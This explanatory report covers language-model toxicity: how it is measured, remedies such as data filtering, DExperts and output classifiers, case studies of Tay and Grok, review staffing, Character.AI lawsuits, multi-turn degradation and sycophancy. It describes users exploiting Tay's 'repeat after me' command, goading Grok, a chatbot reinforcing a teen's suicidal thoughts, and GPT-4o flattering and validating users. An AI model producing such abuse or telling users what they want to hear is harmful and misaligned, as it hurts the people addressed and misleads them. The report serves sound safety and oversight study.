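A toxicity probability of 48% does not mean that 48% of the continuations were toxic. If each continuation has a probability q of being toxic, the chance that at least one of 25 is toxic is

1 − (1 − q)²⁵

Unprompted texts all start from the same point, so the formula applies directly. GPT-2's 33% corresponds to a q of about 1.6%, so more than 98 in 100 texts were acceptable. A batch of 100 would contain at least one toxic text about 80% of the time.

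Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, repeated the GPT-2 test with one continuation per prompt, and 4.2% of the continuations scored as toxic. They describe their prompts as non-toxic, although the collection they drew on includes toxic ones. If every prompt had a 4.2% risk, about 66% of prompts would produce at least one toxic continuation in 25. Gehman and colleagues' figure of 48% is lower, probably because a minority of prompts account for much of the risk. For example, if half of the prompts never led to toxic text and the other half did so 8.4% of the time, the average would still be 4.2%, but only 44% of prompts would produce at least one toxic continuation in 25.

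A company that sends millions of suggestions will send some of the worst cases, even though a person who sees only one faces the average risk. Even the average was too high for a product. *GLaM* (2021), which introduced the large model of that name, describes one toxic suggestion in a hundred as likely to be very problematic for applications.

### Cleaner training text

If models learn abuse from their training text, developers can remove the abusive text before training. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained versions of a 1.4-billion-parameter model on web text after removing every document above a certain Perspective score. With a limit of 0.2, 85% of the documents remained, and the toxicity probability for non-toxic prompts fell from 44% to 28%. With a limit of 0.05, it fell to 17%, but only 22% of the documents remained.

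Filtering the training data means training the model from scratch, but training a finished model further on clean text takes less compute. Gehman and colleagues did this to GPT-2 with non-toxic web documents, and its toxicity probability fell from 48% to 23% for non-toxic prompts and from 88% to 59% for toxic ones. They suggest that some toxicity remains because the model may have memorised some of the toxic text it was first trained on, or because such text is particularly hard to unlearn.

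Training chatbots on clean text has another drawback, because people are often rude to them. *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju et al., 2020) points out that a model trained without examples of abuse has not learned how to answer it. The paper's models often copied the user's wording, so such a model might repeat an insult.

### Steering the choice of words

Developers can also change the decoding step without changing the model. The crudest way is to give every word on a list of slurs and swear words a probability of zero. This lowered GPT-2's toxicity probability for non-toxic prompts only from 48% to 43%.

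A method called PPLM attaches a small toxicity classifier to the model's internal activity. Before each token, the program adjusts that activity in the direction the classifier rates as less toxic. Gehman and colleagues measured a toxicity probability of 17% with PPLM, the lowest in their study. However, they sampled only ten continuations per prompt for this method, which gave it fewer chances to produce a toxic one. PPLM also took 14 seconds per continuation, compared with 0.2 for plain GPT-2.

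DExperts, the method that Surana and colleagues tested, uses two helper models. One has had further training on non-toxic comments and the other on toxic ones. At each step, the program multiplies the main model's probability for a token by

(clean model's probability / toxic model's probability)^α

and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The exponent α sets the strength of the steering, and Surana and colleagues used 1.5. Suppose the text so far is "The crowd began to", and the main model gives "cheer" and "attack" a probability of 0.10 each. If the clean model gives "attack" 0.05 and the toxic model gives it 0.20, the ratio is 0.25. Raised to the power 1.5, this is 0.125, which reduces 0.10 to 0.0125. If the figures for "cheer" are 0.12 and 0.06, the ratio is 2 and the result about 0.28. "Cheer" is now about 23 times as likely as "attack".

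With DExperts, the share of toxic continuations fell from 4.2% to zero, though finding none in a sample only sets an upper limit on the true rate. The helper models were trained on comments that Jigsaw had published with toxicity labels, and Jigsaw's classifier graded the output, so the zero partly reflects agreement between the helpers and the classifier. On prompts from ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements that disparage minority groups mostly without slurs, 1.5% of the continuations were toxic. Running three models instead of one raised the time per continuation from 0.2 to 2 seconds.

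### Checking the finished reply

An output filter uses a classifier to check text after the model has written it. Welbl and colleagues had the model generate as many as four drafts, stopping as soon as one scored below 0.01 on a toxicity classifier. If none did, they used the draft with the lowest score. They chose a different classifier from Perspective so that the same classifier would not both select the drafts and evaluate the results. They also tested the other remedies on the same model, which makes the toxicity probabilities easy to compare.

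| Remedy | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 87% |
| Steering with PPLM | 25% | 76% |
| Training data filtered at 0.05 | 17% | 41% |
| Up to four drafts | 5% | 31% |
| Filtered data and up to four drafts | 1% | 8% |

People's average ratings of samples from the models largely tracked Perspective's, so these improvements were not just an artefact of automatic scoring.

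In a conversation, the program can also discard the reply. Xu, Ju and colleagues at Facebook AI Research added a classifier to the chatbot BlenderBot. The classifier checks both the user's message and the draft reply. If it flags either, the chatbot sends a stock sentence or changes the subject by asking "Hey do you want to talk about something else?" and naming one of 1,087 topics the researchers considered safe.

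The researchers tested BlenderBot on 180 conversations in which paid workers had tried to provoke chatbots into saying something offensive. Human judges found 55% of its replies acceptable without a safety classifier and 87.2% with an ordinary one. A classifier the researchers trained on about 5,000 other conversations of the same kind raised this to 94.4%, which still left ten unacceptable replies in 180.

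Those results come from tests that deliberately provoked the chatbot. In ordinary chats, the chatbot with the best classifier changed the subject in only 0.3% of replies, and people found it about as engaging as before. Adding a second classifier that steered the chatbot away from politics, religion, drugs and medical advice raised the share of acceptable replies under provocation to 96.6%, but the chatbot then changed the subject in 4.8% of replies in ordinary chats. A later chatbot, BlenderBot 3, used the same arrangement. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) describes BlenderBot 3's classifier as a second line of defence and argues that, ideally, the model would be safe enough never to trigger it.

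### False alarms on text about minorities

All of these methods except the word list learn what is toxic from labelled examples, so they pick up the labellers' mistakes. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) traces these mistakes to two causes. Labellers who don't know African-American English often take it for abuse. Many toxic comments also attack minorities, so words such as "gay" and "Muslim" appear unusually often in toxic examples, and a classifier can learn to treat the words themselves as signs of toxicity.

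To measure the effect, the researchers applied several methods to GPT-2 and compared its perplexity on different kinds of harmless tweets. With PPLM, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on tweets in what they call White-Aligned English and by a factor of 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minority identities. Stronger steering widened the gap for every method whose strength they varied. Before any treatment, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on White-Aligned English. It was almost 400 times as high with a method called GeDi at its strongest setting, though no developer would release a model in that state.

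Crowdworkers also compared continuations from the detoxified models with those from plain GPT-2. The detoxified models did worse on prompts in African-American English, where they tended to change the subject. Microsoft's public chatbot Zo had the same problem and would discuss Christianity but not Islam.

An average toxicity score does not show the harm done when a model never mentions Muslims. This omission even improves the score, because the model's text is never falsely flagged as toxic for mentioning them.

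### Instruction-tuned and reasoning models

The models discussed so far were all base models or early chatbots. Instruction tuning has since greatly reduced toxic replies to harmless prompts. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu, 2026) compares base and instruction-tuned versions of two openly available models, using separate sets of harmless and toxic prompts.

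| Model | Harmless prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 20.3% | 98.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 2.6% | 62.8% |
| Mistral 7B, base | 21.7% | 99.5% |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 4.7% | 79.3% |

They call these percentages toxicity probabilities but define them as average scores. That definition cannot be quite right, because some of the percentages are higher than the average maximum score reported for the same model. The figures are still useful for comparing these models with each other, but not with the 48% for GPT-2.

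Instruction tuning therefore helps much less when the prompt is already toxic. Results with ToxiGen prompts are similar. In *Cleansing the Artificial Mind*, Zhang, Jiang and Zou (2026) stress-tested four small instruction-tuned models with these prompts, and 34% to 40% of the outputs were toxic. They then had each model list its own warning phrases, check its text whenever one appeared and rewrite any passage it judged toxic. After further training to prefer the rewritten versions, 8% to 22% of the models' outputs were toxic. These scores again come from Perspective, which tends to overrate the toxicity of text that mentions minorities and to miss veiled insults. ToxiGen prompts encourage both kinds of text, so the true rates could be higher or lower.

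Later training can also undo some of the improvement. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) compared instruction-tuned models with versions that had extra training in step-by-step reasoning. They used 1,200 toxic prompts from Gehman and colleagues' collection and scored only the final answers. With neutral instructions, average toxicity was 17.7% for the instruction-tuned models and 41.9% for models trained on examples of written reasoning. Telling the models not to be toxic lowered the first figure to 13.5% but the second only to 40.9%. Models trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, showed a smaller increase, averaging 31.4% under neutral instructions. The study shows that developers can't assume a model's toxicity will stay low after further training, but because it used only toxic prompts, it doesn't show that reasoning models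 insult people who ask ordinary questions.

For the leading commercial models, the closest public figures are in system cards, the reports that developers publish about their own tests. *Section 8*, a third-party summary of the card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, gives a harmless-response rate of 97.84% on requests that break the company's rules, which means that about one such request in 46 got a harmful response. The rate is 1.4 percentage points lower than that of the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic reports that the newer Claude Opus 5 also maintained a high rate, while refusing fewer harmless requests than most recent models. Because these tests use requests that a model should refuse, and cover drugs, self-harm and other topics as well as toxicity, they do not measure how often models are abusive without provocation in everyday use. That rate is probably much lower.

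### What the classifier cannot see

Most of the numbers above depend on Perspective, Jigsaw's toxicity classifier. Jigsaw defines toxic comments as rude or unreasonable ones that would probably make people leave a conversation. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied the classifier and found problems with both the scores and how researchers used them. In Jigsaw's own early tests, Perspective rated "I am a gay man" as toxic. It gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English a score of 0.97.

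Perspective scores a text without information about who wrote it, to whom, or in reply to what. It therefore cannot distinguish a slur from the same word used among friends, and it would miss the yea-sayer effect, where a chatbot agrees with a hateful message. Short samples also cause errors. Welbl and colleagues noticed that cutting a text off after 20 tokens can split its last word, leaving a fragment that may look like a swear word.

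What a score means is also in dispute. Gehman and colleagues read it as the probability that a text is toxic. Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw set the scale on data in which half of the comments were toxic. This matters a great deal when toxic text is rare. Suppose the scores are accurate for such data, and the classifier gives 0.9 to a reply from a model that is toxic only 4% of the time. The probability that the reply really is toxic is then

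(0.9 × 0.04) / (0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.96) ≈ 0.27

As real abuse becomes rarer, false alarms make up more of what the classifier flags. This may help to explain why Welbl and colleagues' human raters often disagreed with high toxicity scores after the strongest detoxification methods were applied.

Jigsaw also retrained the classifier without numbering the versions. Hartmann and colleagues report that other researchers rescored Gehman and colleagues' prompts with a later version. About 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, a net fall of 49% in toxic prompts. The rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 models on another widely used benchmark. A fall in measured toxicity between two papers from different years may therefore be partly due to changes to the classifier.

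Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day and offers no help with moving to another tool. After that, nobody will be able to use Perspective to check results. Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million texts so that successors can be compared against it. They find the existing alternatives inadequate. Detoxify, the most widely used open one, was trained on Jigsaw's data and uses the same definition of toxicity. OpenAI can change its moderation service without notice while keeping the same name, as Jigsaw did with Perspective. Newer open models such as Llama Guard can judge text against a written policy, but the result then depends on who wrote the policy.

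### Can filters replace human reviewers?

There is a strong case for relying on filters to catch plain abuse. A classifier can check every reply before it goes out, whereas having people do this in a live chat would be too expensive. Human judgement is also an imperfect standard. Welbl and colleagues measured agreement between their raters at 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

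But a toxicity filter detects only toxicity, so it would not block Siri's alarm for the participant who had taken OxyContin. A stock reply can also be a failure. In one of Xu, Ju and colleagues' training examples, a user writes "I hate everyone" and the chatbot offers to talk about Party City, a chain of party shops. A toxicity classifier would rate that reply as safe, but it would be a poor response to someone in despair.

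A filter also makes the same mistake every time, so somebody has to read what it blocked, because running the same classifier over the output again will not reveal the error. Developers still knowingly accept false alarms. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, for example, Anthropic accepts that its filters against hacking will continue to block some harmless requests.

Reading what a filter blocks takes far less time than approving every reply. At the rate in Xu, Ju and colleagues' ordinary chats, the filter would replace 3,000 replies in a million. At 30 seconds each, a person could check those in 25 hours, while checking the full million would take about 8,300 hours. Finding the abuse that the filter missed is harder, because it is scattered among the other 997,000 replies, and the rule of three limits what a clean sample of those can show. So a filter can replace human approval of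 individual replies where the danger is rudeness, as long as people keep sampling both what it blocks and what it lets through. A toxicity filter cannot replace a reviewer who knows the subject where the danger is bad advice.

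## Chatbots posting in public without review: Tay and Grok

In March 2016 Microsoft took its chatbot Tay off Twitter after less than a day because it was posting racist and antisemitic abuse. In July 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI had to silence its chatbot, Grok, on the same platform, by then renamed X, for much the same reason. Both bots published their replies without anyone reading them first, but the two failures had different causes.

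### Tay, March 2016

Microsoft launched Tay on Twitter and two messaging services on Wednesday 23 March. The bot imitated a 19-year-old American girl, and the company described the project as research on "conversational understanding".

Microsoft gave few details of how Tay worked. Its website, which Hobson quotes, listed filtered public data as the main source, along with material by a staff that included improvisational comedians. Microsoft also promised there that Tay would get smarter the more people chatted with it. Experts in Wired's *It's Your Fault Microsoft's Teen AI Turned Into Such a Jerk* (2016) thought that Tay probably ran on a neural network and reused what people told it. Wired also noted that no human made the final decision on what Tay said, whereas people did this for Facebook's assistant M. Microsoft had some reason for confidence, since its similar chatbot Xiaoice had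 talked to millions of people in China without such trouble.

Tay sent more than 96,000 tweets in 16 hours, according to New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm*. Some denied the Holocaust, praised Hitler or called for genocide. Microsoft first blamed "a coordinated effort by some users" (Spokane Public Radio, 2016). On 25 March, Peter Lee of Microsoft apologised and took responsibility for not foreseeing the attack. He wrote that the team had built in a lot of filtering, run user studies with diverse groups and stress-tested the bot, but had made a "critical oversight for this specific attack".

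Five days later, Microsoft accidentally put Tay back on Twitter during testing. Tay posted about drugs and then got stuck in a loop before the company took it down again, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*.

### Repeated on request or generated?

Tay would repeat whatever a user typed after the words "repeat after me". Russell Thomas traced how users discovered this command on his blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016). Users of the politics board on 4chan, an anonymous forum, started a thread about Tay at 11:00 on the first day and baited it for hours without much effect. At about 16:50 a Twitter user stumbled on the command, and five minutes later someone posted instructions on 4chan. Thomas first assumed that Tay had learned the dictated text and reused it, but he soon withdrew the claim after finding no evidence for it.

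The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) reported that many of Tay's nastiest tweets were copies of what users had typed, but it also found offensive tweets that nobody had told Tay to write. When someone asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay answered that Gervais had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". A reporter for MIT Technology Review received a remark about rape after merely doubting that Tay could summarise an encyclopedia entry.

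In *TayAndYou*, the machine-learning blogger Smerity argued instead that many of the replies that drew attention were almost exact copies of old tweets, including an apparently witty one that someone else had posted a month earlier. If so, Tay's training data was toxic before launch, and the bot may not have learned from its conversations at all.

Nobody has published a count of how many of Tay's offensive tweets were dictated, copied or newly composed. Many of the surviving examples are screenshots circulated by trolls, which may leave out the user's command, so the dictated share could be larger than it looks. Researchers use Tay's name for harm that a system itself produces, but a dictated slur is a user's sentence posted from the bot's account. Removing the dictation command would have stopped those tweets, while preventing copied and newly composed abuse would have required cleaner data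 or a filter on the output.

### Grok, July 2025

When X users type "@grok" in a post, Grok replies publicly. Its system prompt, the standing instructions placed before every conversation, influences all of these replies.

The first serious warning came in May 2025, when Grok repeatedly brought up false claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt and published the prompt. It also promised constant monitoring and extra checks on code changes.

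On 6 July xAI added a line to the public prompt telling Grok not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated. A separate code update went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. The next day Grok was calling itself "MechaHitler". NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that Grok named Hitler as the best person to deal with Jews, and that neo-Nazi accounts goaded it into recommending a second Holocaust. According to The Wall Street Journal's *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue*, Grok also gave instructions for harming an X user. xAI switched off Grok's replies on X at about 3:13 p.m. on 8 July, roughly 16 hours after the update, but its private chat stayed open.

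News reports at first linked the posts to the line about political incorrectness, which xAI removed that night. Musk blamed them on Grok being "too compliant to user prompts". Late on 11 July, xAI apologised and said the code update had accidentally added a set of outdated instructions. It said it had run experiments to find which of them caused the problem, and identified three. One was to tell it like it is and not be afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another was to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in the response. The third was to reply "just like a human" and keep things engaging.

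The timing supports xAI's account, since the public line had been in place for two days when the posts began, while the code update had been live for only hours. But the public line and the outdated instructions encouraged similar responses, and xAI described its experiments but not their results, so both may have contributed. The lines that xAI blamed do not appear in the history of its published prompts, so anyone who checked the public prompt on 8 July would not have found them.

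xAI deleted the outdated instructions, rebuilt the system and published a new prompt. It reran the threads that had set Grok off to confirm the fix, and added monitoring tools and checks before release. It had already announced on 8 July that it was now blocking hate speech before Grok posted, which suggests that no effective filter had been doing so.

### How a few lines changed a whole class of replies

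Grok continues a text that includes both its system prompt and the thread it is answering. An instruction to match the thread's tone has little effect when people are discussing football, but it makes another slur a likely continuation when they are trading slurs. xAI found that Grok prioritized agreeing with earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones, over answering responsibly or refusing.

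This may also explain an apparent contradiction. Musk blamed users' prompts, but Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that some of the Nazi references came without any prompting. A user could ask an innocent question in a thread where others had already posted hate, and Grok would pick up their tone.

Such a fault can be hard to find by spot checks. Suppose one thread in 1,000 is hateful. Under the old instructions the bot joins in 1% of the time, and under the new ones 50% of the time. Its overall rate of hateful replies rises fiftyfold, from one in 100,000 to one in 2,000. A tester who reads 1,000 random replies under the new instructions will still see nothing wrong about 61% of the time, because

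(1 − 1/2,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61

Ten tests using only hateful threads would reveal the problem 99.9% of the time. xAI says it normally tests the system prompt against the kinds of people who use X, but its explanation does not make clear whether the code update went through those tests. Tests of the earlier version could not have revealed the problem, because that version had different instructions.

Independent evidence suggests that small edits to a prompt can shift many answers at once. The New York Times put the same questions to Grok under successive prompts, and The Decoder reports that by 11 July xAI's changes had moved Grok's answers to the political right on more than half of the questions. Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination. Because prompt edits have strong but imprecise effects, developers need to test the whole range of replies after changing a sentence.

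### Official action in 2026

The main official actions of 2026 concern images that Grok made. After xAI opened its image tools to all users in December 2025, people used them to undress real women and children in photographs. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that Grok produced at least 23,000 sexual abuse images of children, which then spread on X.

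The British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation in January. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) gives the maximum fine as £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In October Ofcom issued a warning about X's moderation in general, saying that the platform had become faster at dealing with illegal hate and terrorist content but that serious concerns remained, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

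A European Commission investigation was still open in early December. EU law requires X to assess the risks of its services every year, but Vergnolle found that none of X's three reports so far mentioned Grok.

Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies on 23 November. Rankin (2026) reports in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* that Virginia's attorney general argues that for these companies "weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature". SpaceXSI, as xAI is now called, replied that it had acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool. No court has yet decided who is right. If the allegation is true, more reviewers would not have helped much unless they had the authority to overrule product decisions.

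### Should the developers have seen it coming?

In *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017) argue that Microsoft should have expected something like this. They define learning software as software that changes its program in response to its interactions. Its developers cannot know how it will behave after release, because that depends on what strangers teach it. In their view, "ignorance of a program's future behavior is no excuse", and developers should plan for behaviour they have not predicted.

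They want developers to control the environment in which such software first learns, to be open about what they do not know, and to test and filter more than they would for ordinary software. They also want stronger laws, including something like the boards that review university experiments on people. They point to Candid as a safer model. It was a social app whose software learned to recognise hostile posts and held them back. The software wrote no posts of its own, so a mistake affected one user instead of a large audience.

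No team can test everything that users might type, but a team can anticipate some kinds of input. Microsoft did not need to guess the words "repeat after me" to expect that some Twitter users would try to make a chatbot praise Hitler. The trick was not new, since Thomas found the same command in the scripts of ALICE, an older chatbot. Microsoft has a better defence for the sentence about Ricky Gervais, which nobody could have predicted. Still, a developer could have predicted that a bot trained on public posts would sometimes mention Hitler, and blocked the name.

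The weak point in Miller and colleagues' argument is its focus on learning. If Smerity is right, Tay may not have been learning software. xAI says the fault behind Grok's July failure was independent of the underlying model, so that failure did not come from learning either. Both cases would fit a broader premise, that any bot that answers the public will meet people who try to make it misbehave. This was common knowledge by 2025, and xAI had seen in May what a change to Grok's instructions could do.

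### How many people would it take to approve every post?

Tay posted 96,000 tweets in 16 hours, an average of 100 a minute. If a reviewer needs 30 seconds per tweet, 50 people have to be reading at all times. If each tweet gets only a 10-second glance, 17 people are enough. The table also gives figures for a bot that posts a million replies a day. The last column assumes that the service runs around the clock and staff work 40 hours a week, and it doesn't allow for breaks, holidays or busy periods.

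| Posts per hour | Seconds per post | People on duty | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 (Tay) | 10 | 17 | 70 |
| 6,000 (Tay) | 30 | 50 | 210 |
| 41,700 (a million a day) | 10 | 116 | 486 |
| 41,700 (a million a day) | 30 | 347 | 1,458 |

At 30 seconds per tweet, approving everything Tay wrote would have taken 800 hours. At $25 an hour, that is $20,000, which Microsoft could easily have afforded for a one-day experiment. Approving every post would be a much greater burden for a permanent service. According to internal documents that Vergnolle cites, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. At 30 seconds per post, three people could approve 360 posts an hour.

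Miller and colleagues call human monitoring a minimum, especially in the first 24 hours, and say it would have kept all of the offensive tweets from the public. That is true only if the monitors approve tweets before they appear and make no mistakes. They also point out that, with prior approval, the attackers would never have seen their slurs published and might have concluded that the attack did not work.

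Most reviewers would have stopped Tay's slurs at a glance, but some of Grok's posts would have been harder to review. In one thread, Grok claimed that a woman in a screenshot was a particular X user who was celebrating the deaths of white children in the Texas floods. It then drew attention to the user's Jewish surname with the words "every damn time". A reviewer would have to recognise that phrase as a slur to reject the post as antisemitic. The identification also seemed to be wrong. NPR found what appeared to be the same video on TikTok, dated 2021, four years before the floods, and the X account seemed to have no connection to the woman. A reviewer would need more than 30 seconds to check all of this.

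### Cheaper forms of supervision

Reading a sample takes far less work than reading every post. If a reviewer reads a random share s of the posts soon after they appear, an average of 1/s abusive posts will have been published by the time the reviewer finds the first one. For a 1% sample, that is 100 abusive posts, however common the abuse is. At Tay's volume, one person could read a 1% sample in half of each hour. The reviewer would find the first abusive tweet in about 10 minutes on average if one tweet in ten were abusive, and in about 100 minutes if one in a hundred were. A 10% sample would reduce the average number of abusive tweets published by then to ten, but would require five people.

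Microsoft watched Tay's successor, Zo, more closely. According to a Fortune article in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, staff constantly monitored Zo's conversations. They still had to correct it repeatedly after it called Microsoft's own Windows software "spyware" and the Koran "very violent". Monitoring helped staff fix these faults, but users still saw them.

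A staged release, in which a small share of users get a new version first, would have suited Grok better than Tay. X already had hateful threads, so an update applied to 1% of Grok's replies would have produced responses to some of them. Sixteen hours at that level would have caused about as much harm as ten minutes at full scale, provided someone was comparing the new replies with the old. Tay's attackers, however, were outsiders who organised after the launch. Volunteers in a small trial would probably have been more polite, and Microsoft's user studies had already failed to expose the problem.

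The easiest measure is to require staff to stop the bot before they investigate. xAI says it noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July and began investigating immediately, but it did not switch Grok off until 3:13 p.m. Even if staff noticed only just before noon, Grok went on posting for more than three hours. At Tay's rate, that would be over 19,000 posts, though most would presumably have been harmless. The update had also gone live at 11 p.m., when few people are at work. Software could automatically pause a bot whenever a filter flags far more replies than usual, and a person could then decide when to restart it.

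Stopping a bot does not remove its earlier posts from circulation. A week after the incident, xAI explained why its newer model, Grok 4, had been giving strange answers when users asked for its surname. The model had no surname, so it searched the web and found the viral posts about "MechaHitler" (Willison, 2025).

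## Long conversations with companion chatbots: Character.AI

A companion chatbot plays a friend, partner or confidant and talks to one person in private, sometimes for months. Its failures are therefore harder for outsiders to see than those of Tay and Grok, which happened in public. Character.AI runs one of the best-known companion chatbot services. In November 2025, after lawsuits over suicide and self-harm among teenage users, it stopped letting people under 18 have open-ended chats with its characters.

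### The product and the lawsuits

Anyone can create a character on Character.AI for other users to talk to. Some characters are cartoon figures or celebrities, and others present themselves as therapists or doctors, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, notes that the company markets the service as "AI that feels alive". Users talk with a character for weeks or months, and the company stores every exchange, as TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026) explains.

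Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in 2024. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that Setzer had a breakdown closely tied to a romantic and sexual relationship with a Character.AI character. A wrongful-death lawsuit filed in 2024 alleged that the company's chatbots had fostered an exploitative relationship, reinforced Setzer's suicidal thoughts and contributed to his death.

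Other families made similar claims. The New York State Senate's *AI Chatbot Ban for Minors Passes Internet & Technology Committee* reports that Character.AI and Google, which had hired Character.AI's founders, settled several lawsuits in January 2026, some of them over deaths. The cases settled before trial, so they produced no finding on whether the chatbots contributed to the deaths. A separate investigation by several states identified what the Illinois Attorney General calls potential violations of consumer protection and privacy law.

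### The end of open-ended chat for under-18s

On 29 October 2025 Character.AI announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November and could chat for at most two hours a day until then. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that the change affected about 10% of the company's 20 million users. The company said regulators had asked how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". If the harm comes from a teenager's relationship with the chatbot, even a filter that removes every offensive message will not prevent it.

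Nolan (2025) reports in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* that, as a replacement, the company planned features for making videos, stories and streams with the characters. In November it launched Stories, a form of interactive fiction. The user picks characters and a genre and then steers the plot through a series of choices, which leaves far less room for a private conversation to develop.

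Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). On 2 December it named a newly formed company, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, as the winning bidder for its app, brand and models. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) values the bid at more than $32 million. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that $24.7 million of this is cash and that the sale still faces a court hearing in December. Forty attorneys general had warned in October that the limits for minors were voluntary and that a buyer could reverse them.

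### How one bad reply leads to another

Before each reply, the program gives the model as much of the conversation so far as fits, including the model's own earlier replies. If a character declared its love yesterday and that message is still in the input, the character is likely to declare it again today. Grok picked up the tone of hateful threads in the same way, but in a private chat the model has written about half of the thread itself.

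When a model follows the example of its own earlier replies, failures can become much more common in long conversations. Suppose that a reply has a one in 1,000 chance of being bad if the previous reply was good, but a 90% chance if the previous reply was bad. Each run of bad replies then lasts for ten replies on average, and about one reply in 100 is bad over a long conversation, whereas a developer who tested only opening messages would have measured one in 1,000.

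In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured how much worse models perform when a task is spread over a conversation. They took 600 instructions for tasks such as writing code, querying databases and solving arithmetic problems, and split each into pieces. In one problem, the model must work out how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user, played by GPT-4o-mini, first asks only how long before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then adds one fact per message.

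The researchers tested 15 models in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. When models received an instruction in pieces over several messages, they scored 39% lower on average than when they received it all at once. Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate on database queries fell from 97.3% to 43.8%. When the researchers put all the pieces into a single message, models kept 95.1% of their original performance, so splitting the instruction had lost little information.

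Laban and colleagues ran each instruction ten times to separate ability from luck. They measured ability as the 90th percentile score and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. In conversation, ability fell by 16% while unreliability rose by 112%. The models could often still do the task, but their success varied greatly from one run to the next. Lowering the temperature to zero made answers to single messages much more consistent, but a gap of about 30 points remained in conversations.

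The models tended to answer too early, filling the gaps with assumptions, and then relied on their own wrong answers. Reminding GPT-4o of all the earlier facts in every message raised its score only from 59.1 to 65.3, while it scored 93.0 when given the complete instruction.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, blame a misunderstanding between user and model instead. The simulated users never objected to a wrong assumption, and the models treated their silence as agreement. Liu and colleagues argue that larger models cannot solve this because the missing information is not in the conversation. As evidence they cite a constant loss of about 60% across models, but Laban and colleagues' models kept roughly 60% of their performance and lost nearer 40%.

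Newer results suggest that better models help somewhat. Laban's team retested models from GPT-5 onwards in February 2026 and found an average loss of 33%, with some models losing only 10% to 20% on Python tasks, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found the same effect in systems that look up documents before answering, although at least one model kept nearly all of its single-message performance.

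Two other studies used more natural sequences of messages. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) tested six models on 542 programming tasks of eight messages each. In 40% to 73% of the tasks, depending on the model, the code lost some behaviour that had been correct, and later messages rarely restored it. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) used real patients' questions and follow-ups. GPT-5 scored 75.2 out of 100 on the opening question and 59.0 on the first follow-up, though follow-up questions may simply be harder.

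All of these experiments used requests for information or work, which are quite different from companionship. Liu and colleagues' point about silent users may matter even more in a companion chat, because a lonely person who likes what a character says lacks a programmer's reason to correct a wrong assumption.

### Why training on approval produces flattery

A chatbot's reliance on its earlier replies can explain why a conversation keeps going in a bad direction, but not why the chatbot so often agrees with the user. It does so partly because developers train models on people's preferences, and people like to hear that they are right. Researchers use the term sycophancy for this tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

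OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May, the company said the new version had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Among other changes, the update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed the changes together had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

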